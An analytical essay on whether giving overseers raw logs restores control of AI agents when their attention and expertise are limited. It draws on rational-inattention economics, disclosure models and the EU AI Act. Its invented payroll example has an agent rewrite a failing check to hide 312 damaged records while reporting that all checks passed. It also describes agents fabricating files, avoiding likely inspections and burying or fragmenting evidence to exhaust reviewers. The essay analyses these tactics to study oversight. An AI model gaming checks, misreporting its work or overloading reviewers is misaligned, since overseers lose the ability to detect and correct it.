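# Whether access to raw data restores human control when attention and expertise are limited

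## What raw-data access is and what would count as control

Human oversight of AI means that some person or body, the overseer, has the right to approve, stop or correct what an AI system does. Overseers rarely watch the system at work. They rely on an account of it, often written by the system itself or by a second AI. One proposed remedy is to give them the raw record behind the account, meaning the unfiltered logs, sensor readings, code, transcripts or source documents. Whether this restores their control depends on how much of the record they can read and understand unaided. If they need an AI to explain it, that explanation may shape their decisions as the original account did.

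In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer at a payroll company asks an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line) to move customer records from an old database to a new one. Two hours later, the agent asks for permission to delete the old copy. In a 150-word report, it says that every record moved and every check passed. Its 20,000-word log contains each command, each reply from the database and the agent's notes on what to try next. Entries past the middle of the log show that 312 records arrived with damaged bank details and failed a check, and that the agent then rewrote the check to skip them. Both statements in the report are literally true. The damage is a silent defect, an error in an AI's work that the visible checks do not reveal. Nobody can repair it once the old copy is deleted, but the log contains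 all the information the engineer needs to refuse the deletion.

### Five forms of access

Several other arrangements fall between the report and the log, and people who argue about access often have different ones in mind. For each, it helps to ask who chooses the words the overseer reads.

- The whole record. The overseer gets the entire log, with nothing withheld or condensed, and chooses where to look. This is full disclosure. The overseer also bears the full cost of looking.
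- A searchable record. This is the same log with a tool for finding things in it. An engineer who searches for "bank details" lands on the trouble in seconds, and one who searches for "deleted" does not. Search rewards people who already suspect something.
- A sample that the overseer draws. The overseer, or a random draw that the overseer controls, settles which runs or pages to read. If the AI picks the examples, the overseer is back to reading a summary.
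- A summary linked to the record. Each claim in the report carries a pointer to the log entry behind it.
- A summary alone. The overseer reads what the AI wrote and has nothing to hold it against.

The linked summary, which seems the obvious compromise, lets a reader test what the report asserts but doesn't lead them to what it omits. In the payroll case, the engineer clicks on "every check passed" and finds a log entry in which every check does pass, because the agent had already rewritten the one that failed. The report doesn't mention the rewrite, so it has no link to it.

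A summarising layer is anything, human or AI, that selects, condenses or explains the raw record before the overseer sees it. A search tool also counts if an AI ranks its results.

### Having, reading, understanding, acting

A company can truthfully tell a regulator that its engineers have access to every log even if none of them has ever opened one. The word "access" covers four different steps. Having the data means holding a copy, or a permission that nobody can withdraw when its use becomes awkward. Reading the data takes time. Understanding it takes knowledge, because the engineer has to recognize that the rewritten check hides damaged bank details rather than a harmless formatting quirk. Acting on it takes authority and some willingness to use that authority, since refusing approval may mean a missed deadline and an argument with a manager.

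The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own handling of personal data, makes a similar division in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Following a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues, it gives four necessary conditions for effective oversight: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS describes two cases where oversight failed on conditions other than information, so more data would have done little to help. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Its advisers could formally overrule the sorting, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which sent automated demands for repayment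 of welfare benefits, many staff passed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

### A test of control

If access to raw data is only a means to control, we need a way to tell whether it has worked. A usable test is whether the overseer's decision changes when the relevant facts change, but not when only the AI's presentation of those facts changes.

The overseer's decision can be written as D(F, P), where F is the facts and P is the presentation. Suppose that, with full knowledge, the overseer would approve one of two situations, F and F′, and refuse the other. Control then requires that D(F, P) differ from D(F′, P), and that D(F, P) equal D(F, P′) for any two presentations P and P′ that the AI might produce. People are inconsistent, so in practice an experimenter would compare approval rates. If one group of engineers gets the log with the 312 damaged records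 and another gets a clean log, both with the same cheerful report, their approval rates should differ. If two groups get the same damaged log, one with a cheerful report and the other with a dry one, their rates should match.

Each part rules out a failure that the other allows. An engineer who approves everything is unaffected by how the facts are presented, but also by the facts themselves. An engineer who does whatever an accurate report recommends will track the facts closely while the report stays accurate, but would follow a misleading report just as faithfully.

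That second engineer may still make better decisions than a colleague who insists on the log and misreads it. Control is different from decision quality, and much of the evidence on this subject measures only decision quality. A well-made chart can also improve an overseer's decision by revealing a problem that was hard to see in a table of figures. The test still counts this as dependence, because the decision changed with the presentation. That seems right for the purpose, since whoever drew the chart could have drawn a different one. No real overseer would get a perfect score, so it makes more sense to ask how far an arrangement moves people towards one.

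### What it would cost to read everything

Reading speed limits how much disclosed data a person can read. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300.

Suppose that a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day and that each run leaves a log of 20,000 words. Reading all 20 million words would take about 1,400 hours a day, or 175 people reading for eight hours each without breaks or time to think. The company would need 238 readers at the slow end of Brysbaert's range and 139 at the fast end. Brysbaert cites earlier work which found that people cannot read faster than 1,000 words a minute without severe loss of understanding, and even at that speed the job would take 42 people. These rates are for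 ordinary prose, and a log full of commands and file paths presumably takes longer to read.

By the same arithmetic, if each run also produces a 150-word report, one person can read all 1,000 reports in about ten and a half hours. A single log takes 84 minutes, so one full-time reader gets through five or six of the 1,000 a day. Suppose that ten of the day's runs, or 1%, contain a serious defect that the reader would recognise on sight. Five logs drawn at random then have about a 5% chance of including a bad one. Over twenty working days, the chance rises to about 63% if the defect rate stays the same. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to catch a particular deletion in time to stop it, but a fairly good way to find out within a month or two that the agents habitually rewrite checks.

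### Expertise, and who wrote the record

Hiring 175 people to read the data does not guarantee that any of them will understand it. If nobody on the team knows why payroll databases validate bank details, all 175 will read past the rewritten check. Splitting the work among them can even make the problem harder to find. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an agent's failure may have no single faulty step, because a series of locally reasonable decisions can add up to a bad outcome. Someone who reads only part of that series will see only reasonable decisions and miss the failure.

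Expertise in a nearby field is not always enough either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experts over-rely on AI especially when the task lies slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language. The EDPS quotes Lisanne Bainbridge, who raised this difficulty in a 1983 paper on automation. She argued that organisations install a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. On her account, the operator can judge only whether the machine's decisions look acceptable, not whether each one follows the rules.

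Raw data can still come mostly from the agent itself, though people easily take "raw" to mean "independent". In the payroll log, the database software wrote the replies to each command, and the agent wrote nearly everything else, including its plan, its reasons and the new check. Mitchell and colleagues count an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) as part of what an overseer has to follow, and they cite studies in which such reasoning did not reflect what drove the agent's actions. They also cite cases in which agents misrepresented what a tool had returned, or fabricated files to cover a failure. An overseer who reads 20,000 words of the agent's notes is still relying on the agent's own account, just a longer one. The best evidence comes from entries that another system recorded without the agent's involvement, but a log may hold few of them, or they may be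 hard to find among the rest.

### For and against access

The simplest argument for access is that nobody can catch a false account without a record. This holds even if the overseer rarely checks it. Even Mitchell and colleagues, who are sceptical about human oversight as companies now practise it, recommend audits that compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions.

Supporters also hope that access to raw data will deter bad behaviour. This is a familiar idea for people and companies, since a developer who knows that a regulator may open the logs has a reason to keep the product honest. The argument is weaker for the agent itself because it assumes that training has made the agent sensitive to the risk of detection, and that sensitivity can also help the agent avoid detection. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent that can predict what an overseer is unlikely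 to inspect can keep its bad behaviour there. If deterrence works on agents at all, it probably works through inspections they cannot predict, which favours random samples over permanent access to the whole log.

Access helps most with accountability after the fact. Once customers complain about missing wages, investigators know which run to open and can easily spend 84 minutes reading it, though the old database is gone by then.

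The case against starts from a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. He wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, reprints the surrounding passages. Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the person who receives it, and he urged friends to work out what their newspaper cost them once they included the hours spent reading it. The payroll company can store a log for almost nothing, but reading it takes the engineer most of a morning. An engineer who leaves it unread may be making a sensible choice, of a kind economists call rational inattention.

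Simon concluded that a new system eases the load on an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. Agents that turn a one-line request into 20,000 words of log do badly by that standard. In further passages from the essay, in *Information and Attention*, Simon says that the system must condense information, and that its designers should begin by asking how much information it allows to be withheld from everyone else. So the classic argument against handing people everything is also an argument for a summarising layer. Simon was thinking of offices and computers that serve the organisation, but he did recognise the danger of a fast talker. He offered his father's rule of never signing in the presence of a salesman, because a day's delay gives the listener time to find the hole in the argument. A prompt that holds up all further work until the engineer clicks "approve"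 removes that delay.

Mitchell and colleagues describe the problem as of August 2026. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, and those steps are scattered across components that may change or disappear. Users face repeated permission requests and stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its stated plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. That last shortcut would mislead the payroll engineer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that richer logs and better explanations are necessary but not sufficient, because users rarely engage with each detail, explanations can be wrong, and no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or give users knowledge they lack.

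This position paper collects other people's findings and adds no new experiment. Its argument from volume is hard to dispute. Its larger thesis, that overseeing AI weakens the skills oversight needs, has weaker support. Some of that support comes from developers' self-reports and from a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a fairly different task from reviewing logs.

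Both camps want to keep the logs. Foster, who treats oversight as the problem of allocating scarce human attention, assumes that interfaces must summarise because nobody can present a long sequence of decisions in full. The camps still disagree about whether an overseer can find the few pages that matter without relying on the AI under review, or a similar one, to point them out.

### What EU law asks for

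The European Union's AI Act is a prominent attempt to require both records and human oversight by law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's summary. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks, support monitoring after the sale and let the organisation using the system follow its operation. The article does not require logs to contain an agent's reasoning or every document it read. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

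The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated answer instead of properly checking the evidence. The Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

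Of the four steps, these articles best support having the data and having the power to act on it. They also call for overseers who are able to understand it. They barely address reading the data, and none of them specifies how much of a log anyone must look at or how many hours an overseer should have to do so.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

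## Models in which an honest adviser faces a reader with limited attention

A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s supports giving the reader the whole record. One source of information is at least as informative as a second if someone who has the first could produce the second from it, without knowing the truth, by deleting parts or adding noise. Economists call the degraded copy a garbling. The payroll agent's 150-word report is roughly a garbling of its log, because anyone with the log could have written the report. Blackwell showed that, whatever the decision, people who can process information without effort never decide worse, on average, with the more informative source, because they could always make the garbled version themselves and act on that.

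Several economists have asked how much of the result still holds when reading takes effort. They conclude that even an adviser who wants only a good decision sometimes has reason to withhold part of the record. This happens only under narrow conditions, and the benefit goes to someone other than the reader.

### Putting a price on attention

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel that carries information at a limited rate. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) reviews the theory that grew out of this idea. The theory assumes that people cannot take in all the information available to them but can choose what to take in, weighing its usefulness against the effort of processing it.

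The usual measure of how much someone takes in is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let x stand for the facts and y for what the reader ends up perceiving, with probabilities g(x) and p(y) and joint probability f(x, y). Then

I(y; x) = H(x) − E[H(x|y)] = Σ f(x, y) log [ f(x, y) / (g(x) p(y)) ]

where H(x) = −Σ g(x) log g(x) is the entropy of x, a measure of uncertainty. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question whose two answers are equally likely. If a situation is equally likely to be any of three, its entropy is about 1.58 bits. Someone who learns exactly which one it is takes in all 1.58, and someone who learns only whether it is the first takes in 0.92. The reader picks whatever reading gives the highest expected value of the decision minus λ × I, where λ is the price of a unit of information.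 Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, says that the measure owes its wide use mainly to engineering, where it turned out to be the right concept for physical communication channels.

A reader with limited attention makes mistakes but chooses which ones to risk. In an example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, an employer rarely turns away an outstanding applicant or hires a terrible one, but often misjudges those near the borderline. An employer who already thinks well enough of the applicants does best to hire without evaluating them. An engineer who trusts the agent may leave its log unread for the same reason.

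The theory favors raw data by assuming that readers can ask any question of the available information and need attention only to take in the answer. Maćkowiak and colleagues point to experiments in which this assumption fails. People find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90, although each task settles one yes-or-no question and should require processing the same number of bits. The measure suits a reader who can ask somebody knowledgeable better than one who has to work out the answer from the data, as an engineer with a 20,000-word log does. Maćkowiak and colleagues also expect the theory to fit repeated decisions better than new ones, which makes it less suited to oversight of unfamiliar defects.

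### When a well-meaning adviser holds something back

*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) adds an adviser, who first decides what information to make available. The reader knows how the adviser will generate this information, decides how much of it to absorb, and then acts. Both want a good decision, but absorbing information takes effort for the reader, and the adviser gives that effort no weight. The adviser cannot make the reader absorb anything and can only withhold information.

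Their main result is that full disclosure is best for every decision problem if and only if there is a single issue, meaning that only two situations are possible. Readers then have only one distinction to study. With three or more situations, they choose which distinctions to study as well as how hard to study, and they may settle for an easy distinction when one that takes more attention would improve the decision more. If the adviser removes the easy one, the reader may turn to the other. Filtering therefore helps in some problems with several issues, but not necessarily in all of them.

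Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, work out the best filter in a simpler version. The state and the action are both numbers, and the loss is the squared difference between them. The attention cost is κ times the average squared distance between the reader's beliefs before and after reading, a formula that is easier to solve than the mutual information it replaces.

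For any report without redundant messages, they prove that the reader absorbs everything if and only if each pair of messages that lead to neighbouring actions meets the condition

|a′ − a| ≥ √κ × ‖v′ − v‖

Here a and a′ are the two actions, v and v′ are the lists of probabilities that the reader would hold after each message, and ‖v′ − v‖ is the straight-line distance between those lists. The left side measures how far the difference between the messages moves the action, which determines its value to the reader, and the right side measures how far it moves beliefs, which determines the attention it takes. Learning exactly which 312 employees have damaged bank details would change the payroll engineer's beliefs a great deal but wouldn't change the decision to refuse the deletion, so an engineer in this model wouldn't bother to find out.

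### A worked example

Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. For example, an overseer might be setting a dial that should go down, stay put or go up. Let κ be 1. An overseer who reads nothing leaves the dial at 0 and expects an error of 2/3, because the state is one unit from 0 with probability 2/3.

If the adviser discloses everything, the messages "0" and "1" lead to actions that are 1 apart, but they make the reader certain of different states, and those beliefs are √2 apart. Since 1 is less than √2, the reader won't spend the attention needed to separate the messages fully, and does best to learn only which way the state leans. A state of 1 always looks like "up", a state of −1 always looks like "down", and a state of 0 looks like either half the time. After "up", the reader puts probability 2/3 on 1 and 1/3 on 0, and sets the dial at 2/3. The expected error is (2/3)(1/3)²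 + (1/3)(2/3)² = 2/9.

Suppose instead that the adviser sends one message for −1 and another that means "0 or 1". The reader sets the dial at −1 after the first message and at 1/2 after the second. These actions are 1.5 apart, and the beliefs behind them are √1.5 (about 1.22) apart. The report passes the test and the reader absorbs all of it. The error is 0 when the state is −1 and (1/2)², or 1/4, when it is 0 or 1, so the expected error is (2/3)(1/4), or 1/6.

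| What the reader absorbs | Dial settings | Expected error | Attention cost | Reader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Whole record, read as the reader prefers | −2/3 or 2/3 | 2/9 | 2/9 | −4/9 |
| Whole record, read in full | −1, 0 or 1 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Two-message report, read in full | −1 or 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | −1/2 |

The example agrees with Lipnowski and colleagues' full solution for three states. When the states are equally likely, their formulas imply that the best report changes at κ = 1/2, 6/7, 3/2 and 2. Full disclosure is best up to 1/2. Between 6/7 and 3/2, and so at κ = 1, the best report merges 0 with one of the extremes, as in the example. Between 3/2 and 2, the adviser reports some zeros as 1 and others as −1. Above 2, no report is worth reading.

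In the range from 1/2 to 6/7, the adviser "downplays", which means it reports 0 in some extreme cases so that the reader will take the remaining alarms seriously. The share of extreme cases reported as 0 reaches one in four at the top of the range. Downplaying minimises the average squared error, but an overseer whose job is to catch rare disasters might reasonably reject it.

### Whose good the filter serves

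The two-message report cuts the expected error by a quarter, but it lowers the reader's payoff, which counts attention as well as error, from −4/9 to −1/2. A reader with the whole record could have got the same information as the two-message report gives by ignoring the difference between 0 and 1, but preferred not to. No filter in this model can raise the reader's payoff, because taking information away only removes ways of reading the record.

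The model therefore doesn't support the claim that a filter is for the overseer's own good. The good of the people the decision affects may be an excellent reason for one, since the employees waiting for their wages gain from the engineer's effort and bear none of it. But that is also a reason to consider other ways of getting the engineer to read. Filtering is the adviser's only tool in the model, whereas an employer can allow more time or send fewer runs for approval. If such measures brought κ down to 1/2, the reader would absorb the entire record and make no errors.

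Summaries save readers work, but the model leaves out this benefit. In the model, the attention readers need depends only on how much they learn about the state, however many pages they have to search, so a summary doesn't save them any attention by shortening the search. This omission favours full disclosure, and a critic of raw logs can fairly object to it.

The errors also shift between states, which the average does not show. When the state is 1, the error rises from 1/9 under full disclosure to 1/4 under the two-message report. The adviser could have merged 0 with −1 instead, for the same average error, and the reader would then have set the dial at −1/2 rather than 1/2 in state 0. This is a failure of control by the test set out earlier, because the decision differs although the facts are the same, and it happens even though the adviser's only motive is to help.

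### Recommendations for the clear cases

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, study the same problem but model the effort of paying attention differently. The effort their reader needs to take in the adviser's message depends on the mutual information between the message and what the reader perceives of it. Lipnowski and colleagues see this as a model of deciphering direct communication and their own as a model of processing available data, which roughly correspond to reading a report and reading a log.

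In Bloedel and Segal's model, the reader says yes or no. Saying yes is worth s, which can be negative, and saying no is worth zero. Full disclosure is again generally not best, even when the adviser values s exactly as the reader does. The adviser does better to reveal the exact value of s when it is close to zero, where little is at stake, and otherwise to give only a yes or no recommendation. Bloedel, in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, describes this as giving a definitive recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and leaving the reader to learn the rest.

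For the payroll engineer, that would mean full details about a harmless formatting quirk, but the same bare "refuse" for 312 damaged records as for 300,000. The adviser withholds the details of the more serious cases because readers who could see that a case was only moderately serious would pay less attention. If moderate and grave cases get the same message, readers have to attend to both as though they might be grave, and they make fewer mistakes on the moderate ones. The adviser cannot send only recommendations, because the reader would sometimes ignore them.

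Bloedel and Segal's (2019) workshop slides, *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, give two results that limit the argument for filtering. One concerns readers with a fixed capacity for information, as in Sims's original theory, rather than readers who can take in more by making more effort. An adviser who shares these readers' goals always does best to disclose everything, because they will use all their capacity in any case and agree with the adviser on how to use it. The argument for filtering is therefore much weaker for an overseer who already spends every working hour on the logs than for one who could read more but would rather not.

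In these models, the adviser commits to a reporting rule before seeing the facts. The other result is that an adviser who cannot commit will exaggerate, even one who wants what is best for the reader, because in each case the adviser wants slightly more attention than the reader wants to give. The reader learns to discount what the adviser says, and in the end the adviser can convey at most a yes or no answer. An AI that writes each report after seeing how the task went may be in this position unless something holds it to a rule that the overseer knows.

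### Evidence kept from juries

Judges in common-law countries have long been able to exclude relevant evidence when its likely effect on the jury outweighs its value as proof. The usual explanation is that jurors reason badly about certain kinds of evidence. Lester, Persico and Visschers (2012), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, show that exclusion can improve verdicts even if jurors reason perfectly, as long as evaluating evidence takes them effort.

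In their example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles an hour. Any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and a wrong verdict lowers the juror's payoff by 100. Evaluating the first piece of evidence lowers it by 5 and reveals whether the speed was below 20. Evaluating the second lowers it by 35 and reveals whether the speed was between 10 and 50. Together the two pieces determine the correct verdict. If the judge excludes nothing, the juror evaluates only the first piece, for an expected payoff of −35, of which 30 is the expected loss from wrong verdicts. If the judge excludes the first piece, the juror evaluates the second. As with the dial, the decision improves but the reader is worse off, because the expected loss from wrong verdicts falls to 10 while the juror's expected payoff drops to −45.

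The judge here excludes the evidence that is easy to evaluate. Applied to oversight, this is an argument for providing the log without the summary, because an engineer with no 150-word report to settle for might open the log. But the margin is thin. Evaluating the harder evidence saves the juror 40 in expected errors, so a juror who put the effort at more than 40 would skip it and guess, and the expected loss would rise to 50. A judge who overestimated the juror's willingness to make that effort would have done better to exclude nothing.

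Lester and colleagues also find that better evidence can produce worse verdicts. Suppose the easier piece of evidence reveals only whether the speed was below 10. The juror learns so little from it that they evaluate both pieces and always reach the right verdict. If the easier piece also identifies speeds between 10 and 20, the juror goes back to evaluating it alone and is sometimes wrong. A more able jury can also be less accurate, because it learns enough from the easier evidence to stop there. A better dashboard could similarly lead an overseer to look no further and make less accurate judgments.

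Excluding evidence cannot help when all the pieces are complementary, meaning that each is worth more alongside the others, and when evaluating several together takes no more effort than evaluating them separately. The payroll log is somewhat like this. An entry showing a failed check and one showing a rewritten check each mean little alone, but together they reveal the defect. An adviser who removes pieces from such a record can only do harm. Lester and colleagues think evidence is unlikely to fit together so neatly in a trial where two sides present rival stories, and they conclude that the law should leave exclusion to the judge's discretion because no general rule would be right in every case.

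### An aligned assistant that hides things

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies when an AI assistant would limit what a human sees. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share a goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is. Each may see things that the other does not. The assistant interferes with the human's observations if its action leaves the human less informed, in Blackwell's sense, than another action would have with the same effects on everything else.

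Often a perfectly aligned assistant has no reason to interfere. In one example, the assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment that gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the human does best to skip the experiment and gets nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the human runs the experiment only after a successful installation and gains 0.5 on average, so the best assistant turns logging on even though the log exposes its own failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere, as long as the human also plays optimally.

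An assistant can have a reason to hide data when it knows something the human doesn't. Suppose the human asks for a list of ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which of the available versions will work with the other software on the machine. If it can't communicate this, it does best to delete the incompatible versions from the list. It no longer has this reason once it can send messages freely, but Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. They also show that if the human knows the assistant omits exactly the incompatible versions, the human learns more from the shortened list than from the complete one. An optimal assistant never has to leave the human less informed when judged by its whole policy rather than by single actions.

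An assistant that fully shares the human's goal may also show the human something false to learn what the human wants. In one example, the human must choose between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant disguises one of them as a machine built around graphics chips. It observes which one the human picks and uses that to make later choices on the human's behalf. The assistant has no such motive if the human can state the preference and the assistant can also communicate freely.

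The remaining motive for withholding detail is human error, and free communication has not been shown to remove it. In one example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so its readers expect that setting to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), so they err more often when the options seem closer in value. With β at 1, readers of the summary pick the better setting about 98% of the time and gain 3.93 on average. Readers of the manual pick it 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average gain of 3.86.

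The summary does better than the manual, but by less than 2%. The manual does worse because its readers can see when a choice hardly matters, and they then choose carelessly. Its length has no effect, because the calculation leaves out the time and effort of reading. Experiments would have to test whether real readers of technical manuals become careless in this way.

A simulation in the same paper shows what this motive leads the assistant to do as human judgment gets worse. The human picks one of five products after seeing one attribute of each, while the assistant sees the other attribute of only two. When the human picks almost at random, the assistant does best to hide four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself, although it knows less than the human does. As the human's choices become more reliable, hiding products does more harm because it discards what the human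 knows. A well-meaning assistant that badly underrated its overseer would therefore take over decisions it should leave to the human.

### What the adviser and the reader must know

An adviser who filters information needs to know the reader's attention cost, κ. In the dial example, the two-message report passes the reading test only if κ is at most 1.5. If κ is 1.6, the reader ignores the report, leaves the dial at 0 and expects an error of 2/3. If the adviser discloses the whole record instead, the reader learns which way the state leans and expects an error of 2/9 for any κ between 1/2 and 2. An adviser who is unsure of κ therefore has a reason to disclose everything, even in a model built to show the value of withholding.

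Limited memory also restricts what people can do with a record. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2026) models people with limited memory who must work out which of many possible situations is the true one from an endless stream of evidence. They end up acting almost as perfect reasoners would if the possibilities are few relative to their memory, but if there are many, it can be best to ignore some, especially those that seemed unlikely at the start or that leave only weak evidence. Two people who begin with the same beliefs and see the same public evidence may then disagree forever because one has more capacity than the other. A regulator and a developer who share every log could disagree in this way, and a stretched overseer would sensibly stop looking for an improbable defect that leaves faint traces.

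Above all, the reader has to know how the adviser made the report. The two-message report works because the reader understands that the second message covers both 0 and 1. If the adviser labels that message "1" and the reader takes the label literally, the reader sets the dial at 1 whenever the state is 0. The expected error is then 1/3, twice what it would be for a reader who knew the rule and worse than the 2/9 from the whole record. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that, in their games, a human who knows the assistant's policy can hold accurate probabilities about the world even while the assistant interferes, though with more uncertainty than without the interference.

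Few overseers have that knowledge. No one can write down the rule that determines what a language model leaves out of a 150-word report, and the payroll engineer has only the report. An overseer could estimate the rule by comparing a sample of reports with the logs behind them, so access to raw data is useful even to people who will normally read the summary. The estimate would hold only while the AI kept reporting in the same way. It would be least reliable for an adviser with aims of its own, which might report differently whenever it expected nobody to check.

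## Models in which the source of the data wants to steer the reader

A source that gains from a particular decision can often get the reader to make it without lying or withholding anything. When a reader has time for only part of a record, the source can influence which part they read by adding pages, making the subject more complicated, or making some entries more eye-catching. Economists built their models of this with banks, food companies and listed firms in mind. These businesses clearly want to make a sale or raise their share price.

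The models apply to an AI agent if training has made it behave as though approval were the goal, whether or not it wants anything. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In the experiment, 18 language models dealt with customers under incentives that conflicted with honesty. With no instruction to deceive, they lied in about a quarter of the rounds in which they owed the customer something. They lied about as often to trusting customers as to wary ones.

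### Burying the page that matters

*Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2017) models a seller and a buyer with limited attention. One feature of the product decides whether it suits the buyer. With probability α the feature is worth g to the buyer, and otherwise the buyer loses l, so a buyer who learns nothing more accepts if α is above l/(g + l). If g is 1 and l is 3, for example, the buyer accepts if α is above 75%. When α is above the threshold, more information could only lose the sale, so the seller prefers to say nothing.

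If the law forces the seller to point out the feature, the seller complies but also points out many features that don't matter. The buyer can study only two features in depth, cannot tell beforehand which ones matter, and spends effort on every notice. Persson proves that as notices become easier to send, the seller sends more irrelevant ones and the buyer does worse. Although every notice is true, the buyer ends up accepting, much as if the law did not exist.

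Suppose a reader can open 50 documents and has no way to tell in advance which one is decisive. The chance of finding it is 5% if the source discloses 1,000 documents and 0.5% if it discloses 10,000. The reader may also stop trying. If finding the document is worth 5,000 minutes of the reader's time and each document takes two minutes to read, opening 50 takes 100 minutes. That effort is worth 250 minutes on average with 1,000 documents but only 25 with 10,000, so a sensible reader faced with the larger set opens none, even though the source has disclosed everything.

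The result assumes that sending notices takes almost no effort, which is truer of a language model than of a bank. It also assumes that the reader has no good way to search. A keyword that screens out nine in ten of the irrelevant documents brings the odds back to about 5%, unless the source can write more documents that contain the keyword.

As an example, Persson cites an analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest American banks, whose disclosure statements had a median length of 111 pages. That shows overload, but it doesn't show that the banks intended it, since fear of lawsuits would produce the same length. In a case on shareholder disclosure, the US Supreme Court warned that managers afraid of liability might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". An agent's 20,000-word log could likewise be long only because nobody trained the agent to be brief, and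 the reader would have the same chance of finding what matters as if the length were deliberate.

### Making the subject harder

In Persson's model, a seller can defeat even a rule that requires a short, plain statement of whatever matters, by changing the product. A landlord can split one monthly rent into charges for maintenance, utilities, parking and moving in. A card company can add fees and rewards that partly cancel out. The total stays the same, but a buyer who can study only two components now learns very little from them. As splitting becomes cheaper, the seller splits further, until nothing the buyer can learn from two components would change the decision. Persson calls this complexification and concludes that the regulator has to regulate the product, because rules about communication cannot cure the problem.

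The payroll agent could do something similar. Instead of rewriting one check to skip 312 damaged records, it could add 312 separate exceptions, each with a clear and accurate note about one employee's record. An engineer who read two of the notes would see only two small exceptions. A rule that agents may not write exceptions to their own checks would help, but a better log format would not help much.

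In both results, the seller confuses the buyer only because the buyer accepts by default. If the buyer refuses by default, the seller has an incentive to simplify the product and explain it, starting with whatever is most likely to look good. An approval process therefore affects how an agent with a stake in approval would write. Confusion helps the agent if silence or a tired engineer's click counts as a yes, but hurts it if the engineer refuses anything the report hasn't made clear, though such refusals also cause delays for the company.

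### How required disclosure can mislead

*Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention* (Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh, 2004) models a source that may stay silent but may not lie. Fully attentive readers would treat silence as bad news, which would push almost every source to disclose. But real readers notice an announcement more readily than its absence. Before 1994, for example, the US salad dressings that printed their fat content were mainly low-fat brands. When a new law made all brands print it, the fattier ones lost market share, so buyers had evidently not worked out what the missing labels meant.

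In the model, a share d of readers takes in what the source discloses, and a smaller share w notices when it discloses nothing and draws the right conclusion. Everyone else keeps their prior belief. If the quality of the source's news is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the source withholds everything below

(d − w) / (2d − w)

If 80% of readers notice disclosures and 40% notice when the source discloses nothing, the source withholds the worst third of its news. When there is only a single subject, requiring more disclosure always makes average beliefs more accurate.

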